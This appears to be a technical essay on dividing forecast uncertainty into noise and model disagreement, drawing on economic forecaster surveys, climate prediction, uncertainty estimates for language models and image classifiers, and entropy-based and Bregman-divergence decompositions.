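Surveys of professional forecasters ask each participant for a single forecast of inflation or growth and for the probabilities of various ranges, so researchers can compare disagreement with uncertainty. The law of total variance applies to the average of the participants' distributions, with V as the participant. The within term is the average of the variances they report, and the between term is their disagreement, measured as the variance of their mean forecasts.

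Economists have often used disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty because single forecasts are easier to collect than probabilities. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, tested this on matched answers from the American survey. Disagreement tended to be smaller than the uncertainty the forecasters reported, although the two were positively related. Giordani and Söderlind (2003), in *Inflation forecast uncertainty*, viewed disagreement more favourably as a measure. They also found that forecasters underestimate inflation uncertainty, so the reported variances are also an imperfect standard.

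Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain the gap with the same division into shared and individual errors. Each forecaster's error consists of a shock that hits everyone, such as an unexpected jump in oil prices, and a part of the forecaster's own. Disagreement reflects only the second part, so

uncertainty = disagreement + perceived variance of the common shocks

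If disagreement stays at 0.2 while the variance of the shocks rises from 0.3 to 2, uncertainty more than quadruples, from 0.5 to 2.2. Lahiri and Sheng conclude that disagreement is a reliable guide to uncertainty only when the variance of the shocks is stable, and that its reliability also depends on how far ahead the forecast is made.

In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2021) found that the relationship between uncertainty and disagreement in the European Central Bank's survey was too weak to matter economically. Allowing for calm and volatile periods did not change this.

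Nobody could have foreseen the common shock, so much of it may be noise, unlike the shared errors of climate models. If so, a small between term correctly measures disagreement and is misleading only if read as a measure of the total variance.

### The signal-to-noise paradox

A model can also produce too much noise. *A signal-to-noise paradox in climate science* (Scaife and Smith, 2018) discusses climate model forecasts that predict the real climate better than they predict that model's own simulations. The best-known case is the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores that strongly affects whether northern Europe has a mild, stormy winter or a cold, calm one.

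To test a seasonal forecast, a centre runs its model many times for each of a series of past winters, starting each run from slightly different conditions. With V as the winter, the law of total variance splits the variance of all these runs into the signal, which is the variance of the winters' averages, and the noise, which is the average variance among runs for the same winter. If the signal is a share s of the total variance, the average of many runs has a correlation of √s with any single run. If the model is right, a real winter should behave like one more run, so the average should have the same correlation with reality.

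Suppose instead that the correlation is 0.2 with a single run and 0.6 with the real winters. In the model, the signal is 0.2² = 4 percent of the variance and noise is the other 96 percent. But a forecast with a correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36 percent of the real variance, so noise can be at most 64 percent. A forecaster who trusted the model's split would underestimate how well the model can predict real winters.

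In 2014, Scaife and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.62 for this oscillation, based on 20 winters. With so few winters, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.83, so luck could explain much of the gap. *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply* (Smith and colleagues, 2020) examines forecasts for whole decades over sixty years and concludes that the models underestimate the predictable signal by a factor of about ten. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so extracting a signal ten times too weak takes a hundred times as many runs.

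Researchers have proposed several explanations. Hardiman and colleagues (2022), in *Missing eddy feedback may explain weak signal-to-noise ratios in climate predictions*, suggest that storms in the models reinforce shifts in the jet stream too weakly. Strommen and Palmer (2019) propose that the real atmosphere switches between a few preferred patterns, which are less persistent in the models. Weisheimer and colleagues (2019) ran a model over more than a century of winters and found the paradox in recent decades but not in the middle of the 20th century, so part of it may depend on the period. In a 2024 review, Weisheimer and colleagues still consider the cause an open question.

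### Questions with several right answers

Variance attributed to disagreement between models can also be noise. Suppose two equally weighted models give an event probabilities of 0 and 1, and its true probability is 0.5. Their average is right, but the split attributes the whole variance of 0.25 to disagreement and none to noise.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with language models. They used TriviaQA, whose questions have one correct answer, and MAQA and AmbigQA, whose questions have several. For the questions with several answers, they estimated the true distribution of answers from how often English Wikipedia mentions each fact. For example, one question asks for a component of the fire triangle, and the counts give heat a probability of 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. The true epistemic error is the distance between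 this distribution and the model's.

Each method then had to rank the questions by this error. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate really has the larger error, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows results for one method that compares three language models and another that measures how much the meaning of one model's answers varies:

| Estimate of epistemic uncertainty | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
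|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Variation in Gemma 3's answers | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Both methods do well when a question has one right answer, but little better than chance when it has several. For the most ambiguous questions, many methods ranked the errors in the wrong order more often than not. Tomov and colleagues prove that no method can recover the epistemic part from a single predicted distribution. The earlier yes-or-no example has the same limitation.

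The test depends on Wikipedia counts being the right standard. A model that always answers "oxygen" makes no factual mistake, but the test gives it a large error for not naming heat and fuel as often as Wikipedia does. Tomov and colleagues obtained similar distributions from two other collections of text, and their conclusions held when they randomly altered the distributions. This shows that the counts are stable, but whether frequency of mention is a form of noise depends on which of the three views one takes.

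Results also vary with the method. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, apply the law of total variance to the probability that a language model gives to an answer. They estimate the parameter term from how sharply that probability changes when the model's parameters change slightly. On TriviaQA, where the three-model comparison had done well, the parameter term was close to chance at predicting whether answers were correct. Combined with the noise estimate, it scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA, whose questions have several conflicting plausible answers.

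### Do the two estimates move separately?

A program that classifies photographs could refer a clearly visible but unfamiliar object to a person, who may be able to identify it. If something blocks the view, only a new photograph will help, so the program could request one. To choose between these responses, it needs estimates of model disagreement and noise that each respond only to their own source of uncertainty.

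Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of the twelve methods that can split uncertainty into noise and epistemic parts, the rank correlation between the two estimates across images was at least 0.78, so the second estimate added little to the first. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rare in ImageNet and the networks learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation to be at most 0.45. They calculated that limit from the networks' own epistemic estimates and the disagreement among human labellers, so it depends partly on the estimates being tested.

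de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, defend the split against this kind of evidence. If noise and ignorance really occur together, good estimates of them must be correlated. They propose changing one source at a time instead. Retraining on between 1 and 100 percent of the data should change only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling between 0 and 100 percent of the training labels should change only the noise estimate. Each time, they correlate the estimates with the resulting loss of accuracy. A simplified version of the test for an ensemble trained on ImageNet gave these correlations, ignoring their sign in the last column:

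| Estimate | With its own source | With the other source |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Noise | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The epistemic estimate passes the test, so the high correlations in the earlier benchmark do not prove that both estimates fail. The noise estimate does fail, because it also changes with the amount of data. However, a correlation measures how steadily an estimate changes, not by how much, so a small but steady drift would score as badly as a large one. The test also uses averages over a whole data set, so a method could pass it and still mislabel individual photographs.

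The good result for the epistemic estimate does not hold for every way of training. When de Jong and colleagues adapted networks already trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10, each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the source it was not meant to measure. The figures in the table use the entropy-based split. On four smaller data sets, a version that applies the variance formula to the networks' raw scores did worse with every method, and its epistemic estimate rose and fell with the label noise.

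### Remedies

Some forecasters don't need to separate noise from model disagreement. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide immediately. Such a forecaster needs only the total uncertainty to be right, and can check it against outcomes.

For those who need the labels, the most direct remedy is a wider list of models. In the parabola example, including a quadratic model alongside the straight line would reduce the noise estimate to zero. But the forecaster has to think of the right model to add, and no list covers everything. Aldomà and colleagues recommend modelling the inputs as well, so that the system can recognise a case unlike its training data. This would flag x = 2 as outside the observed range, but would not show that y is 4 there.

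Held-out outcomes can be used to correct the size of the estimates. A seasonal forecasting centre can compare past forecasts with what happened, then enlarge the signal and shrink the noise to match. *JUCAL* (2026) adjusts the noise and epistemic estimates of an ensemble of classifiers together. After adjustment, the epistemic estimate fell as the training data grew, on all six data sets for the larger ensembles and on five for the smaller ones. The noise estimate usually showed no such trend.

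This is the expected pattern, but Young warns against treating it as proof, since disagreement between networks can shrink for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. In the hidden-switch problem, the hedged forecast of 0.5 would pass every calibration test on ordinary data, and only an observation from a situation the switch affects would help.

Another approach is to estimate the two parts by separate methods. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a measure of how far a photograph lies from the training data, and the correlation between the two was only 0.15. For language models, *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity from the different ways a question can be read. A question such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" is ambiguous whether or not the model knows the results, but the variation in the model's answers depends on both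 the ambiguity and what the model knows. The method detected ambiguous questions better than methods based on answers, with less computation.

Jiménez and colleagues advise users in high-stakes settings to check for bias separately, compare several methods and treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. Treating the estimate as a lower bound suits models with shared errors. In the example with a shared variance of 6, the ten models' disagreement is 3.6, well below the combined forecast's expected squared error of 6.4. But the bound fails for the two models that give probabilities of 0 and 1 to an event whose true probability is 0.5. Their disagreement is 0.25, yet learning the true probability would not improve the combined forecast, which is already 0.5.

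## Measures other than variance

The between-model term is zero whenever the models have the same mean forecast, even if they disagree about everything else.

### What variance misses

Suppose two equally weighted models forecast tomorrow's change in a share price. Under the first, the price rises or falls by $1 with equal probability, and under the second, it rises or falls by $3 with equal probability. Both forecasts have a mean of zero, so the between-model variance is zero and the within-model variance, (1 + 9)/2 = 5, is the total variance. Yet the models have no outcome in common, and a single day's trading would show which one is right.

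Models with the same mean and variance can disagree just as completely. A third model might give "no change" a probability of 3/4, and a rise or fall of $2 a probability of 1/8 each. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, the same as the calm model's, but again the two share no outcome. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) gives a geometric example. Points spread evenly around a circle have the same mean and total variance as points clustered at two opposite ends of it. The paper is about choosing the next measurement when the distribution of outcomes can have several peaks. In that case, a rule that looks for a large variance between models' means may miss the most informative measurement. On three test problems, the paper's entropy-based rule did at least as well as every alternative tested, including variance.

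Some forecasts have no finite variance. If the flour forecaster starts with vague priors for both the mean weight and the noise variance, then after three bags the forecast for the next one follows a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. The law of total variance does not apply to this forecast, but the forecaster can still give an interval. If the three weights have an SD of 2 grams, the 95 percent interval is their mean ± 10 grams. A fourth bag makes the variance finite, and if the SD stays at 2 grams, the variance is 15 squared grams.

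Categories cause a different problem. Variance is defined only for numbers, so categories must be coded as numbers, and the result depends on the codes chosen. If two equally weighted models predict a patient's disease, and one gives measles a probability of 1 while the other gives flu a probability of 1, the between-model term is 0.25 when the diseases are coded as 1 and 2, but 1 when they are coded as 1 and 3.

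### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, whatever the outcomes are called:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The surprise of an outcome y is −log₂ p(y), which is larger for less likely outcomes. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in bits. It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes.

Like variance, the entropy of an averaged forecast splits exactly into two parts:

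H(Y) = Σᵢ wᵢ H(Y|Mᵢ) + I(Y; M)

The first part is the average entropy within the models. The second is the mutual information between the outcome and the model:

I(Y; M) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_y p(y|Mᵢ) log₂ [p(y|Mᵢ)/p(y)]

The mutual information between the model and the outcome measures how much each model's probabilities differ, on average, from the averaged ones. It is zero only if all the models with weight give the same probabilities. It equals the average fall in the entropy of the outcome when the forecaster learns which model is right, which is also the average fall in the entropy over models when the forecaster sees the outcome.

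In the share-price example, the averaged forecast has four equally likely outcomes, so its entropy is 2 bits. Each model's forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, which leaves 1 bit of mutual information between the model and the outcome. The models' disagreement therefore accounts for half of the total entropy, although it contributed nothing to the variance.

The same formula works with an unknown parameter in place of the model. For a coin with unknown bias p and a flat belief about p, the total is 1 bit. The average entropy over all values of p is 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 for the mutual information. The table compares the epistemic shares for three beliefs, all with a mean of one half:

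| Belief about p | Epistemic share by variance | Epistemic share by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from 0 to 1 | 33% | 28% |
| Beta(100,100) | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 100% | 100% |

Entropy ignores any order among the categories. A credit rating, for example, might be poor, fair, good, very good or excellent. A forecast split evenly between poor and excellent has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as one split evenly between poor and fair. Coding the ratings from 1 to 5 gives these forecasts variances of 4 and 0.25, but it treats all the steps as equal. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) call that assumption debatable in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*. They instead reduce the rating to yes-or-no questions in a way that respects the order, and measure the uncertainty of each answer. On 23 data sets, this method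 detected wrong predictions better than ordinary entropy or variance.

### Objections to mutual information

Many machine-learning researchers use mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that such a measure should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them.

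One requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance, which a flat belief usually represents. In the table, the flat belief has a mutual information of 0.28 bits, while the belief that p is either 0 or 1 has the maximum of 1 bit. But a forecaster with the second belief has ruled out every value in between, and so arguably knows more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance.

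For someone forecasting a single toss, however, the figures are right. Learning p would leave most of the uncertainty under the flat belief, because the coin would still land at random for nearly every value of p, whereas under the other belief it would reveal how the coin will land. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply similarly that the measure depends on how far the candidate forecasts are from their average, not on how many there are. Variance would not satisfy the critics on this point either, since the variance of p is also lower under the flat belief (1/12) than under the other (1/4).

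Another proposed property is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a belief shifts without changing width. A belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 both have a variance of 0.013, but their mutual information differs. Wimmer and colleagues give 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second figure should be 0.043, so the difference is much smaller than they report.

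They also question whether the parts should add up to the total. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two maxima are equal, an additive split leaves nothing for noise, even when the process is noisy. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), four of whom co-wrote the critique, later defended addition in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They define the total as the smallest penalty the forecaster can expect now, the noise part as the penalty to expect after learning the true probabilities, and the epistemic part as the difference. The parts then add up by definition, although the noise part is still the forecaster's current estimate.

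### Variance for each class

Sale and colleagues propose a version of variance that works for categories. Score each class k as 1 if it occurs and 0 if not, and let θₖ be its unknown probability. The law of total variance applies to each score, and adding over the classes gives

Σₖ Var(Yₖ) = Σₖ E[θₖ(1 − θₖ)] + Σₖ Var(θₖ)

Each term in the sum is the split for a yes-or-no event, so the result does not depend on how one numbers the classes. Treating the four possible price changes in the earlier example as classes gives a total of 0.75, of which 0.5 is within the models and 0.25 between them. The models' disagreement therefore accounts for a third of the total, compared with half by entropy and zero by the variance of the price change. Unlike mutual information, this measure leaves the epistemic part the same when a belief moves without changing its spread.

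Measuring uncertainty separately for each class can show what kind of data to collect. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on scans of patients with and without cancer. For one scan, its epistemic uncertainty was almost zero for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so they suggest asking an expert to label more examples of those two. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives a similar example with handwritten digits. For one ambiguous image, the noise estimate is reliable for the digit 4, but the model needs more pictures of 2 and 6.

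*Not Just How Much, But Where* objects that variance makes rare classes look unimportant. The variance of θₖ cannot exceed μₖ(1 − μₖ), where μₖ is the average probability of the class, so it is always tiny for a rare class. Suppose half of the models give a dangerous disease a probability of 0 and the other half give it 0.02. For a common, harmless condition, half give 0.49 and half give 0.51. The variance is 0.0001 in both cases, even though the models disagree about whether the disease is possible at all.

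The paper divides each variance by 2μₖ, which gives 0.005 for the disease and 0.0001 for the harmless condition. The sum over classes approximates the mutual information, measured with natural logarithms. In a test on photographs of diabetic patients' eyes, the program could pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Using the new measure for the severe grades reduced the risk of missing serious disease by 35 percent compared with mutual information, and by 56 percent compared with variance. The drawback is that moving a belief once again changes its epistemic uncertainty.

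### One law behind both splits

Alamri and colleagues show that the variance and entropy splits are the same law with different measures of distance. Take any curve φ that bends upwards and draw its tangent at a point b. At any other point a, the curve is above the tangent, and the height of the gap is the Bregman divergence:

B(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(a − b)

For φ(x) = x², the tangent at x = 1 has height 5 at x = 3, where the curve has height 9. The gap is 4, the squared distance between 3 and 1. In general, the gap at a between this curve and its tangent at b is (a − b)². If φ is the negative of the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, the gap is the quantity that mutual information averages.

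Now replace the squared distance in the definition of variance with B. The tangent's slope drops out of E[B(Y, E[Y])], because Y − E[Y] averages zero, and what remains is E[φ(Y)] − φ(E[Y]). For any V, adding and subtracting the same quantity splits this in two:

E[φ(Y)] − φ(E[Y]) = {E[φ(Y)] − E[φ(E[Y|V])]} + {E[φ(E[Y|V])] − φ(E[Y])}

The first bracket is the average spread of Y given V, and the second is the spread of the means. When φ(x) = x², this is the law of total variance. When φ is negative entropy and Y is scored 0 or 1, φ(Y) is always zero and the equation becomes the entropy split. Other researchers had already published the general identity, for example in work on grouping data into clusters. Alamri and colleagues add the link between the two standard splits.

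With more than two categories, Y becomes a list of scores, with a 1 for the category that occurs and a 0 for each of the others. The mean of this list is the list of category probabilities, so forecasts with different probabilities always have different means. This is why mutual information and class-by-class variance both reflect the disagreement over the share price.

The curvature of φ explains the dispute about moving a belief. The curve x² has the same curvature everywhere, so the measure it produces depends only on the spread. With natural logarithms, the curvature of negative entropy is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01, so the same spread gives a larger value near 0 or 1. Alamri and colleagues prove that moving a belief without changing its spread leaves a measure in this family unchanged only if φ has constant curvature. No measure in the family can therefore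 have this property and also give extra weight to rare classes.

The formula also shows that spreading a belief out around the same mean cannot lower its mutual information, as Hofman and colleagues point out. Spreading the belief out raises the average of an upward-bending φ or leaves it the same, and φ at the mean does not change, so the second bracket cannot fall. Wimmer and colleagues raise the objection that mutual information can fall in this case, and both *Not Just How Much, But Where* and Grünefeld and colleagues repeat it. The example in the original critique compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not test the claim, and the mutual information in it rises with the spread, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

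### Matching the measure to the task

Each curve corresponds to a penalty for forecast errors. The curve x² corresponds to squared error, and negative entropy corresponds to the logarithmic penalty, which is −log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The epistemic part is the expected reduction in that penalty from learning V, so the natural choice is the penalty that the user of the forecast faces.

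Some users only need a yes or no, and lose the same amount whenever the answer is wrong. If two equally weighted models put the chance of rain at 60 and 90 percent, such a user will say "rain" whichever model is right, and would gain nothing from knowing which. With chances of 30 and 90 percent, the answer depends on the model:

| Chances of rain under the two models | Epistemic share, wrong answers | Epistemic share, squared error | Epistemic share, log penalty |
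|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| 30% and 90% | 50% | 38% | 30% |

In December 2025, Hofman and colleagues tested these three penalties on three tasks. In the first, a program could decline to answer when it was too uncertain. They proved that it should decline the cases with the highest expected penalty, which is the total uncertainty measured with the penalty used to score the answers. They confirmed this for all three penalties with an ensemble of decision trees that predicted types of forest cover. The task therefore calls for total uncertainty, although researchers often use it to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

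In the second task, networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs had to recognise images from other collections as unfamiliar. Mutual information did best in all nine combinations of method and collection, but it beat squared error by only 0.004 to 0.013 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. The measure based on wrong answers scored 0.04 to 0.13 lower. Sale and colleagues had also found little difference between mutual information and class-by-class variance on such tasks.

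The third task was to choose which images a person should label next, and success was judged by the share of wrong answers. The measure based on wrong answers did best because it picks images for which the models would give different answers and ignores differences in confidence that would not change the answer.

The first and third results support matching the measure to the penalty. The second is harder to interpret, because recognising an unfamiliar image involves no forecast penalty to match. Hofman and colleagues caution that the ranking may change with the kind of unfamiliar image.

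The full formula of Alamri and colleagues also has a term for errors in the forecaster's probabilities. This term is the divergence between the averaged forecast and the true distribution, so calculating it requires knowing the true distribution.

### Price or log price

Even a forecaster who uses variance has to choose a scale for the outcome. Suppose one model gives a price of $20 or $80 with equal probability, and another gives $10 or $160, also with equal probability. The mean prices are $50 and $85, so the between-model term is positive. On a logarithmic scale both models are centred on $40, so the term is zero.

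Draper's oil forecast shows the effect on a real problem. If the forecasts and errors are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the terms for the log price follow from his published figures:

| Source | Share of the variance of the price | Share of the variance of the log price |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40% | 37% |
| Models | 40% | 34% |
| Error of a single model | 20% | 29% |

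The shares change moderately when the price is measured in logs, so that a doubling counts the same at any price, but the scenarios' contributions to the between-model term change more. The two scenarios with a collapse in OPEC production account for 71 percent of that term for the price but only 29 percent for the log price, with the other ten scenarios accounting for the rest.

A refinery that must buy a fixed number of barrels loses money in proportion to the error in dollars, so the price itself is probably the better scale for the refinery. An analyst who judges forecasts by their percentage error should use the log of the price.

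Mutual information avoids the choice between price and log price, because changing from one to the other rescales p(y|M) and p(y) by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. But its share of the total entropy depends on the units, because the entropy of a continuous outcome does. Suppose the total is 7 bits with prices in dollars, and the mutual information is 0.7 bits, or 10 percent. In cents, the total rises by log₂ 100 to 13.6 bits and the share falls to 5 percent. In thousands of dollars, the total is about −3 bits, and a share has no meaning. Shares of variance, by contrast, are the same in dollars and cents but change when prices are converted to logs.
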